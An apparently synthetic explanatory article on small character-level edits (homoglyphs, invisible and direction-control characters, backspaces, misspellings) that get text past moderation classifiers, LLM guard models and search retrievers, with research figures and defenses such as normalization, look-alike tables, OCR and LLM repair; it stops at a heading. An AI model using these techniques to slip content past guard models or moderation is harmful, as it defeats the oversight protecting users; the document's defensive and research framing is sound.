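# Small text edits that get past moderation and retrieval filters while looking harmless to people

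## What text filters do, and what makes an edit look harmless

A text filter is a program that decides what happens to a piece of writing before people or other programs can use it. Email providers use filters against spam, social networks use them against abuse, and chatbot companies use them to check what users type and what the chatbot answers. Search engines are filters in a looser sense, since they select a handful of documents from millions for the person searching. All these programs work from numbers computed from the text, whereas a person sees shapes on a screen and understands what they mean. An adversarial edit exploits that difference. It is a small change meant to make a model misjudge a text while people still read it as intended.

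Spammers were the first to make such edits in bulk. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, from the early 2000s, Fawcett describes how mail filters looked for telltale phrases and spammers responded with distorted spellings that most people could still read. According to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), research on the problem began in 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few changes of wording could get a message past the spam filters of the day and leave it readable. The subject drew wide attention only from 2014, after researchers fooled image-recognition networks with imperceptible changes to pictures. By then, filters were also being used to detect insults. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) found that misspelled insults, still plain to any reader, got far lower scores from Perspective, a service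 from Google and Jigsaw that rates how "toxic" a comment is. The model behind Perspective has changed since, but in *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested an updated version on their own benchmark and still reported "troubling shortcomings". Researchers also continue to study attacks on spam filters, as in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025).

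### One message through the pipeline

The owner of a fictional gardening forum has banned talk of chess, which stands in here for whatever a real filter has to keep out. A member submits the message "Anyone for a game of chess on Sunday?"

The forum's computer receives text as a row of code numbers. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, represents "chess" as 99, 104, 101, 115, 115. A careful filter starts with Unicode normalization, which converts characters the standard counts as equivalent to one standard form. Many homoglyphs (characters that look like others but have different codes) come through that step unchanged, and the filter treats them as different letters unless it also has a table of look-alikes.

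The program then splits the row into tokens, the units of text a model processes, which are often pieces of words. A common word such as "Sunday" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. From the tokens, a neural network computes an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text. Training tends to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, though only roughly. The last step reduces the embedding to a single score between 0 and 1, such as 0.96 for the invitation to play chess.

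The filter then compares the message's score with a threshold, the score at which it switches from allowing to blocking. If the owner has set the threshold at 0.5, the forum blocks the message.

Besides blocking or releasing a text, many systems can send it to a human reviewer. The filter in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) catches requests outside a chatbot's job and outputs a probability, so the operator can choose when to refuse a request and when to escalate it. The gardeners' forum might likewise block everything above 0.8, release everything below 0.3 and send the rest to a moderator. Using scores to decide which items human reviewers see first, or at all, is called triage. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the New York Times planned in 2017 to have Perspective check all comments first and flag the abusive ones for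 the paper's moderators.

Outsiders can rarely see whether software or a person made a moderation decision, but the time it took offers a clue. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long the social network Bluesky took to attach warning labels to posts. Some kinds of label appeared at scale within seconds, which suggests automation, while others took hours or days, which suggests human review. The only other evidence of how Bluesky divides this work is its own transparency reports.

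### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any message that contains a forbidden word. The forum's owner could write one in a minute, without embeddings or scores, and could explain every verdict. But it would block a complaint about rooks eating seedlings, and let through a chess term with a stray character in the middle. To catch such altered words, some of the mail filters that Fawcett describes removed embedded punctuation before they scanned the text, and treated its presence as further evidence of spam.

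A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and a moderation classifier is one that scores users' posts for breaches of a content policy. For Perspective, Google and Jigsaw collected millions of comments and asked panels of ten people to rate each one on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy". The model learns whatever patterns go along with the ratings, which may have little to do with the raters' reasons. When Hosseini and colleagues negated nine insulting phrases, mostly by adding the word "not", the scores fell by only 6 to 15 percentage points, and none dropped below 65%. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that most of the training comments that named a race, religion or gender were labelled "toxic", so the model also came to associate the identity terms themselves with toxicity. The paper adds that Perspective had improved a good deal by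 2020.

A similarity filter compares the embedding of a new message with stored embeddings of texts on a forbidden topic. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b it is

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The forum's owner could store a few dozen chess messages and block any post that comes too close to one of them, with no training at all.

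Chua and colleagues tried the mirror image of this, flagging a request when its similarity to the chatbot's stated task was too low. Two of their measures matter here. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of offending items that the filter flagged. On 17,201 machine-written test pairs the similarity filter had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.42, so its flags were nearly always right and more than half of the off-topic requests got through. A classifier that they trained for the job reached 0.99 on both. The training and test pairs came from the same generator, however, and on three outside collections of harmful requests that classifier caught between 74% and 83%. (A second trained model, slightly weaker on the home test, caught 86% to 99%.)

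Search by meaning uses the same arithmetic. A dense retriever is a search system that ranks documents by the similarity of their embeddings to the query's. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents that a retriever has fetched for it, so a document that ranks too low can't inform the answer. According to *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a fast first stage usually picks a small set of candidates out of millions, and a slower model then ranks them by processing the query and each candidate together. The slower model can't recover a document that the first stage left out.

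Guard models are the newest of the four. A guard model is a separate model that judges whether a prompt to a language model, or its answer, is safe. Many guard models receive both the prompt and the answer but are told to judge only the answer, to keep the user's intent separate from the chatbot's behaviour (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025, *Guarding the Meaning*). In practice, guard models and moderation classifiers overlap. For example, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used OpenAI's moderation classifier to check every chatbot reply before a participant saw it, and replaced any flagged reply with a new one until one passed. The study also put a report button on every reply and told participants that no automated filter is perfect. Nobody reported a reply, which may mean that the filter worked well or only that the chatbots produced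 little objectionable text.

### Where to put the threshold

Every filter that produces a score makes two kinds of mistake. It makes a false negative when it lets a harmful text through, and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. The ten messages below, with invented scores from the gardeners' chess filter, show how the number of each changes as the threshold moves.

| Score | Message | About chess? | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
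|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Anyone for a game of chess on Sunday? | yes | block | block | block |
| 0.88 | White should have castled earlier. | yes | block | block | block |
| 0.71 | My rook endings are hopeless. | yes | false negative | block | block |
| 0.62 | The rooks are eating my seedlings. | no | release | false positive | false positive |
| 0.55 | I pinned his queen and won her. | yes | false negative | block | block |
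| 0.46 | The queen left the hive this morning. | no | release | release | false positive |
| 0.34 | He offered a draw and I took it. | yes | false negative | false negative | block |
| 0.27 | Check the beds for slugs after rain. | no | release | release | release |
| 0.12 | I moved the roses to the back border. | no | release | release | release |
| 0.04 | Tomatoes need more water this week. | no | release | release | release |

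At a threshold of 0.8, the filter misses three chess messages and blocks no gardening posts. At 0.5, it misses one chess message and blocks one gardening post. At 0.3, it catches all the chess messages but blocks two gardening posts. No threshold gets all ten right, because the post about rooks in the seedlings scores higher than two of the real chess messages, and only a better model could change that order.

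The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the total harm at the three thresholds is 3, 11 and 20, and the owner should choose 0.8. If a false negative is ten times as bad, the totals are 30, 11 and 2, and the third threshold is best. Spam researchers mostly faced the first case, since losing a letter can matter a great deal, while an unwanted advertisement is a nuisance. Fawcett cites one group that set its threshold at 0.999. He also notes that the harm depends on what the filter does next, since deleting a message for good is much worse than moving it to a folder that the user can still check.

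The share of blocked posts that are actually offending also depends on how common offending posts are, and in the table they were five out of ten. Suppose instead that only 10 posts in 1,000 concern chess and that the filter makes errors at the same rates as it did at 0.5. It catches 8 of the 10 but also blocks 198 of the other 990, so only about 4% of the posts it blocks concern chess. Real filters separate the classes far better than this toy, but false positives remain common even among the highest-scoring posts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an average of 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hatefulness score were merely offensive, with no protected group as their target. An operator therefore can't simply lower the threshold until the filter catches every offending post.

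The margin is the distance between a text's score and the threshold, or how far an edit must move the score to change the filter's decision. With the threshold at 0.5, the invitation to a Sunday game has a margin of 0.46. The message about the pinned queen has a margin of only 0.05, so a rewording that lowers its score slightly can get it past the filter.

### Three meanings of "looks harmless"

People who write about adversarial text often call an edit harmless-looking, and they mean at least three different things by it.

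Sometimes an edit looks harmless because nobody can see it. The stored characters change, but the text on the screen looks the same. The survey by Liu and colleagues includes work in which unusual encodings changed search results without changing how the words looked. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that invisible changes to images have no clear counterpart in text, because two different sequences of text "are never entirely indistinguishable". That is true for a program that compares character codes, but not for a person looking at a screen. Only the edit looks harmless in these cases, not necessarily the message. A threat edited this way can get past the filter, but it still reads as a threat to whoever receives it, and a moderator who opened it would have no trouble judging it.

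Other edits are visible but pass for a typo or ordinary wording. People read misspelled text with little effort and sometimes don't notice the errors, according to psychological research cited in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025). Many odd spellings online are also deliberate and innocent. It is harder to define when a change of wording looks harmless. Morris and colleagues propose four conditions that such an edit may have to meet: it keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar, stays close to the original letter by letter, and arouses no suspicion. They illustrate these with variations on Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" leaves the line fluent but alters its meaning. Replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning, but nobody would believe that Shakespeare wrote it.

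These conditions strongly affect published results. The same researchers asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether edits made by two well-known synonym-swapping methods preserved meaning. The ratings averaged 3.28 and 2.70, below the 4 that the researchers considered a fair minimum. When they tightened one of the methods so that its edits better preserved meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A large part of the earlier success came from sentences whose meaning had changed, and a filter that changes its verdict on those is not necessarily making a mistake.

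How suspicious an edit can look and still work depends on who is reading. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of viewers of a pirated boxing match, who gladly accept a cropped picture because they are on the pirate's side. In a case of harassment, the onlookers are neutral, and the material only has to remain recognisable. A spammer may have no original text to preserve and can write anything that delivers the advertisement. An undetectable edit helps an attacker but is seldom necessary. The researchers looked for a real product that an attacker could threaten only with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

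In the remaining sense of "looks harmless", the whole text is innocent before and after any change, and only the model's response to it is unusual. Pinneri and Louizos give an example from a guard model whose scores run from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the threshold at 0.5. The reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." scored 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." scored 0.41, so the guard model classed a polite refusal as unsafe. They call this a label flip, a change in the filter's verdict when the meaning of the text has not changed. A reader would have to see the score to know that anything was wrong.

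The same can happen in search, where a query with one word changed may read normally but make the retriever return different documents. This may well mislead the reader, who trusts the results. By contrast, an invisible edit to a threat misleads only the filter, and the recipient still understands the message.

### What the editor knows

A test of a filter also depends on how much the person making the edits can find out about the filter. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US standards institute's terminology, lists knowledge among the main features of an attacker, along with goals and capabilities. In a white-box test, the editor has the model's learned parameters and perhaps its training data. In a black-box test, the editor can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a score that shows how close the text is to the threshold or just a verdict on which side it falls.

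Biggio and Roli treat white-box results as an upper limit on the damage, and they shouldn't be read as a forecast of what ordinary users will manage. Passing a white-box test is some reason to trust a filter, but a filter that fails one may still hold up against people who see only its verdicts. Black-box results are closer to daily life, though the amount of information available to black-box attackers varies widely. Hosseini and colleagues had no access to Perspective's model or data, but its public demonstration page returned a score for any phrase they typed. Search engines reveal even more, since each query returns a whole ranked list. Biggio and Roli also observe that anyone who knows what a filter is for can guess what sort of data its makers trained it on.

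The chance of getting past a filter also depends on the number of attempts, which an operator can limit. Hosseini and colleagues suggest temporarily blocking a user after several failed posts, which slows trial and error. A success rate measured with unlimited attempts is therefore a poor guide to the success rate on a service that locks people out after five.

Claims of robustness need the same care. Gilmer and colleagues note that later work had already shown 18 proposed defences to be weaker than their inventors reported. They also suggest checking whether a filter appears safer against a better-informed attacker than against a less-informed one. It never should, because the better-informed attacker can do everything the other can. If it does, the test probably failed to find the stronger attacks.

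## Characters that look alike but are stored differently

A word-list filter that blocks "chess" checks for one sequence of five character codes. Other sequences can look the same on screen, and the filter misses them all. Classifiers, guard models and search engines can fail in the same way because they also start from the stored characters.

### From code points to shapes

Unicode gives each character a number, called its code point. An encoding turns each code point into one or more bytes, the units computers use to store and send data. Nearly all websites use the UTF-8 encoding. To show the text, a program converts the bytes back into code points and follows any control characters, which are instructions such as "start a new line" or "write from right to left". A font then supplies a glyph, or drawn shape, for each character that has one.

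Readers can't tell from displayed text which code points produced it. *Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) points out that many different encodings can produce text that looks identical. Some of this duplication is deliberate. The capital A looks much the same in the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets, but each version has its own code point because programs that sort names or convert capitals to lowercase have to tell them apart.

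Unicode can represent é as a single code point, inherited from older standards, or as a plain e followed by a separate accent. The word "café" can therefore be stored in two standard ways.

| Version | On screen | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| é as one character | café | 99, 97, 102, 233 | 99, 97, 102, 195, 169 |
| e plus an accent | café | 99, 97, 102, 101, 769 | 99, 97, 102, 101, 204, 129 |
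| Either one, after normalization | café | 99, 97, 102, 233 | 99, 97, 102, 195, 169 |

Both spellings occur in ordinary text because different devices and programs produce different ones, and a reader can't tell them apart. But a search for one misses the other unless the program normalizes both. The last row of the table uses a form of Unicode normalization called NFC, which joins a letter to its accent wherever a single code point exists for the pair. Another form, NFD, splits all such pairs into a letter and a separate accent. A filter can use either form, as long as it applies the same one to the message and its own word list.

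Neither form changes look-alikes from other alphabets. If each letter of a five-letter word has two look-alikes, the word has 3⁵ = 243 spellings that look the same, and invisible characters add more. Nobody maintaining a word list could enter them all by hand.

### Four ways to change the text and keep the picture

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, sorted edits of this kind into four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reordering and deletion.

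An invisible character has a code point but no shape or width. Most exist for typesetting, for example to mark where a long word may break at the end of a line. Inserting one in the middle of a short word changes nothing on the screen, but it changes the stored text, and a tokenizer may split the word into unfamiliar pieces. Replacing a letter with a homoglyph, a character that looks like it, has a similar effect.

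Reordering relies on how Unicode handles text that mixes writing directions. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a Hebrew sentence that quotes an English book title changes direction twice. Unicode stores the letters in reading order and has rules for displaying them. It also includes control characters that override those rules, so text can be stored in one order and displayed in another. Deletion uses older control characters, such as the backspace. The stored text contains extra letters followed by control characters that erase them. If the display applies these characters, readers see nothing unusual, but a model may still process the extra letters.

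How well these edits stay hidden depends on the software. A font may draw supposed look-alikes differently, or show a box for a character it lacks. Deletion is the least reliable of the four because most systems drop the erased letters when someone copies the text. In the 2023 search study, most web browsers also showed traces of the edit. Deletion mainly matters where people can send raw text directly to a program.

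### What the 2021 experiments found

Boucher and colleagues tried the four classes on five tasks: translating, spotting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and classifying emotions. They tested five open models and three commercial services, with at most five edits per sentence. They looked for the most damaging edits using an automated search that could submit as many versions as needed but had no access to the models' internals.

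All eight systems were vulnerable to at least some of the edits. In tests on 250 toxic sentences, three of the four classes of edit reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters, the fourth class, had no effect on it or on the models for names and emotions, probably because their tokenizers routinely discarded them. Perspective was also vulnerable, though the researchers tested it on only 50 sentences.

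Hiding the model's probabilities gave almost no protection in a test where attempts were unlimited. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, choosing among three verdicts, and the search tried to force each verdict in turn. About a third of these attempts succeed with no edit, because one of the three verdicts is already the right one. With five edits, up to 80.0% succeeded when the search could see the probabilities, and 79.6% when it could see only the verdict. A limit on failed posts, which Hosseini and colleagues had suggested for Perspective, would probably have given more protection.

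The four classes are hard to compare by number of edits, since a single edit could mean one added character or, for reordering, a sequence of ten. With ten hidden edits per sentence, the attacks worked only about as well as five earlier methods that misspell or reword the text, but an attacker can keep adding hidden edits without any visible change.

These results are for models from 2021, whose designers, according to the paper, "appear to have ignored them completely". Look-alike letters still work on some newer targets. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector of machine-written English and found that its average score for machine-written texts fell from 0.98 to 0.59 when look-alikes replaced a fifth of the letters. Replacing more letters made little further difference.

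### Search engines

In a search engine, the mismatch can arise in the stored page or in the query. To study both, Boucher and colleagues copied Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easy English that had 224,219 articles at the time. They made eight versions of each article, one unchanged and seven with different hidden edits. Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, could index the whole collection. For Google and Bing, the researchers could use only 100 random articles, and Google had still not indexed some of the pages after they had tried for a year.

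They measured three things. *Disruption* is the share of the ordinary results that disappear when the query contains a hidden edit. If S(x) is the set of results for an ordinary query x, and S(x′) the set for its altered twin, then

disruption = 1 − |S(x) ∩ S(x′)| / |S(x)|,

where the bars stand for the number of results in a set. Suppose a search for "tomato blight" returns ten pages, and the altered query returns only four of those ten. The disruption is 0.6. *Hiding* records whether an altered page fails to appear for the ordinary query, and *surfacing* whether it does appear for the altered one.

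A page that scores high on both hiding and surfacing almost never appears for people who type the words themselves, but it appears prominently for people who copy them from an altered post. The researchers warn that this could help a disinformation campaign, because someone who copied a name in good faith might find only pages that agreed with the post. They report that the edits worked against all three search engines and against the chatbots that Google and Bing had connected to search, although Google usually found the right article despite two of the invisible characters. Most of the evidence comes from a site built for the experiment, so it shows how search engines handled such text in 2023 but not how often ordinary users come across it.

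### Visible changes to Chinese characters

Chinese offers more ways to alter text than English does, because many characters consist of parts that are characters themselves. For example, 加 ("add") contains 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). A writer can set the parts side by side as separate characters, or swap them for similar shapes from another script. Readers notice the odd writing but can usually still read it.

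Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested how twelve language models from six developers moderate such text. They took 980 posts from existing collections and labelled each as hostile, abusive, benign or too dependent on context to judge. In every post they marked the decisive words, such as an insult or the name of the group under attack. They altered only these words, only the surrounding text, or both. In 157 of the posts, the decisive words and the surrounding text had the same number of alterable characters, which allows a fairer comparison between altering one and altering the other.

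Across 176,916 pairs of original and altered posts, the false negative rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false positive rate by 4.7. The models kept 77.3% of their correct decisions when only the decisive words were changed, 81.6% when only the surrounding text was changed, and 68.3% when both were. Changing the decisive words therefore had a larger effect, but changes elsewhere in the post also reversed many correct decisions. The false positive rate rose by similar amounts in both places, 5.1 points for the decisive words and 4.8 for the surrounding text. Perhaps odd writing itself makes the models more likely to flag a post.

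The edits reversed 24.3% of the models' correct decisions overall, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points because the edits also turned many wrong answers into right ones. On the 157 balanced posts, the models agreed with the labels only about 65% of the time before any edit. The people who labelled the full collection also often disagreed with each other. Before they settled their differences, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the changed verdicts must therefore concern borderline posts. For an operator estimating how many extra mistakes to expect, the 6.1- and 4.7-point figures are a better guide than the 24.3%.

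The evidence about human readers is stronger. Two annotators, shown 572 altered characters one at a time and without context, identified the original in 99% of cases. The characters should be even easier to recognize in a full sentence.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to transcribe each post and explain its meaning before giving a verdict. Depending on how strictly the researchers scored these answers, 17% to 34% of responses first went wrong in the transcription, 10% to 15% in the explanation, and 27% to 39% only in the verdict. Restoring the characters perfectly would not correct the last group of errors, which probably includes many that the models would also have made on the original posts.

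### Normalization and look-alike tables

Normalization is the easiest fix to try first. NFC and NFD each give "café" a single stored form, whether the é was entered as one character or as an e plus a combining accent. A more drastic form, NFKC, also replaces many stylistic variants, such as the wide letters used in East Asian typography and the decorative alphabets popular on social media, with plain characters. Some of those variants carry meaning, however. NFKC turns 10² into 102, which is acceptable in a copy that only the filter uses but not in the post that members read.

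Creanga and Dinu found that look-alike letters got 41% of the machine-written texts in their test past their detector. NFKC normalization left that figure unchanged, but using a lookup table to replace common look-alikes with Latin letters cut it to 2%. They tested one detector in one language and knew which kind of substitution they were repairing, so 2% is probably close to the best case.

The best-known table comes with the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the current guidance from the body that maintains the standard. The latest version appeared in August 2026. To judge from the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), it brought only small clarifications. The guidance describes how to reduce any text to a "skeleton":

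1. Split accented letters into letter and accent, as NFD does.
2. Drop the characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace every remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes.
4. Apply NFD again.

Two texts are confusable if their skeletons match. To make a skeleton, the procedure puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, so that reordering doesn't affect the comparison, and replaces certain characters with standard look-alikes. The digit 1, for example, becomes a lowercase l, and œ becomes o followed by e.

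The Consortium designed this mainly to check whether one name, such as a web address or username, could pass for another. It warns that skeletons are not for display and may change from one version of Unicode to the next. They are also poor input for a classifier trained on ordinary writing. The table replaces 1 with l and m with rn, so the classifier would receive "11 tomatoes" as "ll tornatoes". The forum's owner could safely compare the skeleton of a post with the skeletons of her forbidden words, but for a trained model she would need a smaller table that leaves digits and ordinary Latin letters unchanged.

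The order of the steps can also matter. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compared NFKC with the Consortium's table of about 6,565 look-alikes and found that they convert 31 characters differently. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old printed books into s, the letter it stands for, while the table turns it into f, the letter it resembles.

Look-alike mapping mostly harms people who write in other alphabets. The Russian word for litter, сор, consists of three letters that look like the Latin c, o and p. A filter that maps them to Latin turns the word into "cop", so a forum that bans talk of the police would block a Russian member's post about litter. The Unicode Consortium warns that a test for look-alike words in another alphabet will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words, and suggests taking context into account. For example, a Cyrillic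 look-alike of "circle" is unremarkable in a Cyrillic web address but suspicious in front of ".com".

A filter could reduce the harm by mapping only words that mix alphabets. This would leave ordinary Russian unchanged but miss English words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, as "scope" can be. Mixing scripts is also normal in some languages. Japanese combines three, so the Consortium's rules count the combination as a single writing system.

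### Removing what nobody can see

A filter can delete most invisible characters from its working copy of English text without losing anything. Boucher and colleagues' *Bad Characters* recommends this wherever the application allows it, and otherwise suggests adding the characters to the tokenizer's vocabulary so that the model at least recognises them.

Other languages need some of these characters. In a Unicode Consortium example, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible "non-joiner" inside it and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs the non-joiner to be spelled correctly, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without a related character, the "joiner". Some emoji use the joiner too. The female astronaut is made of a woman, a joiner and a rocket, so a program that strips the joiner splits it into two emoji.

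The Consortium's default rules for names now exclude both characters, but it advises that systems meant to allow natural spelling accept them where a language requires them. The same compromise would suit a message filter, which would keep the non-joiner in the Persian word and drop it from the middle of an English one, where it serves no purpose.

Direction controls need more care, because a filter has to undo the overrides without disturbing text that really does run from right to left. Boucher and colleagues suggest either warning about the controls or rearranging the stored text into the order that appears on the screen. Rearranging undoes a reordering edit in English, but it reverses genuine Hebrew words because it stores their letters as they appear from left to right. This does no harm when a program compares two skeletons, since both get the same treatment, but a classifier trained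 on Hebrew in its normal order would receive every word backwards.

Deletion characters are simpler to handle because few people have a reason to send a backspace character inside a message. The filter can either apply the deletion before the text reaches the model or refuse the message.

### Reading the text as a picture

All these repairs require someone to anticipate which characters will be used. A more general approach is to draw the text as an image, recover the letters with optical character recognition (OCR, software that reads text in pictures), and give the result to the original model. The filter then starts from the same picture as the reader, so hidden differences in storage should disappear.

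*Bad Characters* (Boucher and colleagues) tested this defense on a translation model, with 500 altered sentences for each class of edit. Rendering the text and reading it back with OCR stopped every edit that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. The researchers had tuned the OCR program to the only font in the test, which helped. Even so, its occasional mistakes on unaltered text lowered translation quality by 6.2%. A forum would risk such mistakes on every post, though nobody has tampered with most of them, and would need the computing power to render and read each one. Members who use emoji, or a script that the OCR program handles badly, would probably see more errors.

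The method also protects only against edits that don't change how the text looks. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) shows that small visible changes can mislead models that read text as images, although at least four out of five people surveyed still judged each altered sentence correctly.

*SinoGlyphBench* supports the same conclusion for Chinese. For shapes borrowed from other scripts, the models kept 76.2% of their correct decisions on the balanced posts when given text and 80.7% when given images. For characters split into their parts, using images instead of text lowered the figure from 83.6% to 78.1%. Two of the twelve models could not process images, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to treat images as a general fix.

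### Restoring the text with a language model

A fixed table can also fall out of date. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, found new look-alikes in every year of a collection of offensive tweets from 2009 to 2022. They therefore tried language models, which can infer what an unfamiliar character stands for from the rest of the sentence.

From 1,000 real tweets, the researchers collected 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words, which they used to alter 29,846 other tweets whose original wording they knew. They then tested how well two models, GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, could restore the originals using two methods. In the indirect method, a program replaced every non-Latin character with a blank and the model filled in the blanks. In the direct method, the model chose which characters to replace. The researchers scored the results by their cosine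 similarity to the original tweets. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.96 with the direct method and 0.91 with the indirect one, which blanks out the whole word when every letter is a look-alike. Unrepaired tweets scored 0.64, and NFC normalization did not change that score.

Repairing disguised text improved hate-speech detection. On 700 real tweets, four detectors had F1 scores (a single number that combines precision and recall) of 0.24 to 0.52 on the unrepaired text. After direct repair by GPT-4o-mini, they scored 0.56 to 0.69, almost the same as on text that people had restored by hand. Training the detectors on disguised tweets also helped a good deal without repair, but doing both worked better still.

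The comparison is not entirely fair to the older tools. Two of the four, Unidecode and cyrtranslit, convert Cyrillic by sound, so the Russian сор becomes "sor" instead of the "cop" that a reader sees. The other two are standard Unicode normalization. The comparison did not include a table of look-alikes, which worked well for Creanga and Dinu. Unidecode still beat the smaller language model on the real tweets, 0.69 to 0.65, so the benefit of using a language model depends on having a capable one. That model must also run on every message before the filter can begin.

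Cooper and colleagues studied mostly Cyrillic look-alikes, considered only those that imitate Latin letters, and left disguised punctuation to future work. Both of their methods treat any non-Latin character as a candidate for replacement. That suits English tweets, but it could turn a line of Greek poetry quoted by a user into nonsense in Latin letters.

A simpler use of language models is to warn the moderating model that someone may have disguised the characters. In *SinoGlyphBench*, this warning added only 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points to the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the characters were disguised. Wang and colleagues also caution against blocking text just because it looks unusual. Dialect spellings, mixed scripts and playful typography are not harmful in themselves, and a filter that blocks them will mostly affect people who were not trying to evade it.

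## How a misspelling changes what the model reads

Unicode normalization and look-alike tables don't change an ordinary misspelling because every character in it is a normal letter. Most people would understand "My gardrn needs rain" at once, but a filter's tokenizer may have no single token for "gardrn".

### How tokenizers split a word

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a fixed list of words and pieces of words, usually tens of thousands or more. Developers generate the list from a large collection of text before training the model. Most use byte-pair encoding, WordPiece or Unigram. The examples below use real procedures with tiny invented vocabularies.

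Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in the training text, as *Broken-Token* (2025) explains. Each merge adds a token to the vocabulary. A string therefore becomes a token only if it was frequent enough in that text, which is why *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) treats the vocabulary as a clue to the training data.

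To split a new word, the program applies the merges in the order it learned them. Suppose they were e + n, a + r, d + en, g + ar and gar + den. The program then builds "garden" up into a single token:

g, a, r, d, e, n → g, a, r, d, en → g, ar, d, en → g, ar, den → gar, den → garden

If a typist hits r instead of the neighboring e in "garden", the result is "gardrn". The tokenizer can then apply only two merges, a + r and g + ar, which leaves four tokens, "gar", "d", "r" and "n".

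WordPiece is the method that splits words into pieces for BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that many later filters and search engines build on. It takes the longest piece in the vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of the remainder, and so on. Two number signs (##) mark a piece that continues a word. If no piece matches at some point, BERT replaces the whole word with one "unknown" token.

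Unigram gives every piece a probability and chooses the split with the highest product. Suppose "garden" has a probability of 0.0004, "ard" and "den" 0.0002 each, "gar" 0.0001, "rn" 0.001 and each single letter 0.01. Unigram keeps "garden" whole because the product for "gar" and "den" is only 0.00000002. For "gardrn", the best available split is "g", "ard", "rn", which is twice as probable as "gar", "d", "rn".

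| Method | "garden" | "gardrn" |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | garden | gar, d, r, n |
| WordPiece | garden | gard, ##r, ##n |
| Unigram | garden | g, ard, rn |

Changing one letter can replace a familiar token with three or four fragments, which differ from one tokenizer to the next. Some misspellings do less damage. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "robustnessd". BERT's tokenizer still produces the usual "robust" and "##ness", followed by one extra piece, so the model has a good chance of recovering the word.

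### From tokens to a different embedding

The model looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token in its vocabulary. It learned the vector for "garden" during training from the many sentences that contain the word. It learned the vectors for "gar" and "rn" from a mix of unrelated words, so they are weak evidence that a text is about gardens.

The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mix of the others, and the weights depend on how well the vectors match. In "My garden needs rain", the vector for "rain" would normally include information from "garden". In the misspelled version, it draws on several fragments instead, so the error also changes the vectors of correctly spelled words. The model then combines all the vectors into one embedding, for example by averaging them. The misspelling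 changes both the inputs and the weights, so it also changes the embedding, which can change a filter's result.

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how corrupting text changes its tokens, using five families of tokenizers. When they corrupted a tenth of the text, each changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while each deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7. They also tested how well cosine similarity from nine embedding models matched people's ratings of how alike two sentences are. The models kept 87% to 89% of their original performance when a tenth of the words were deleted, but only 51% to 63% when a tenth of the characters were replaced at random.

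The two rates are not equally severe, though, because a 10% chance of changing each character damages far more than a tenth of the words. A five-letter word, for example, has about a 41% chance of containing at least one error. Tao and colleagues also compared edits that disturbed the same number of tokens, and found that deleting words moved the embedding about three times as far as misspelling them. The models evidently recovered part of the meaning from the fragments and the surrounding words.

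### Why a filter and a chatbot can disagree

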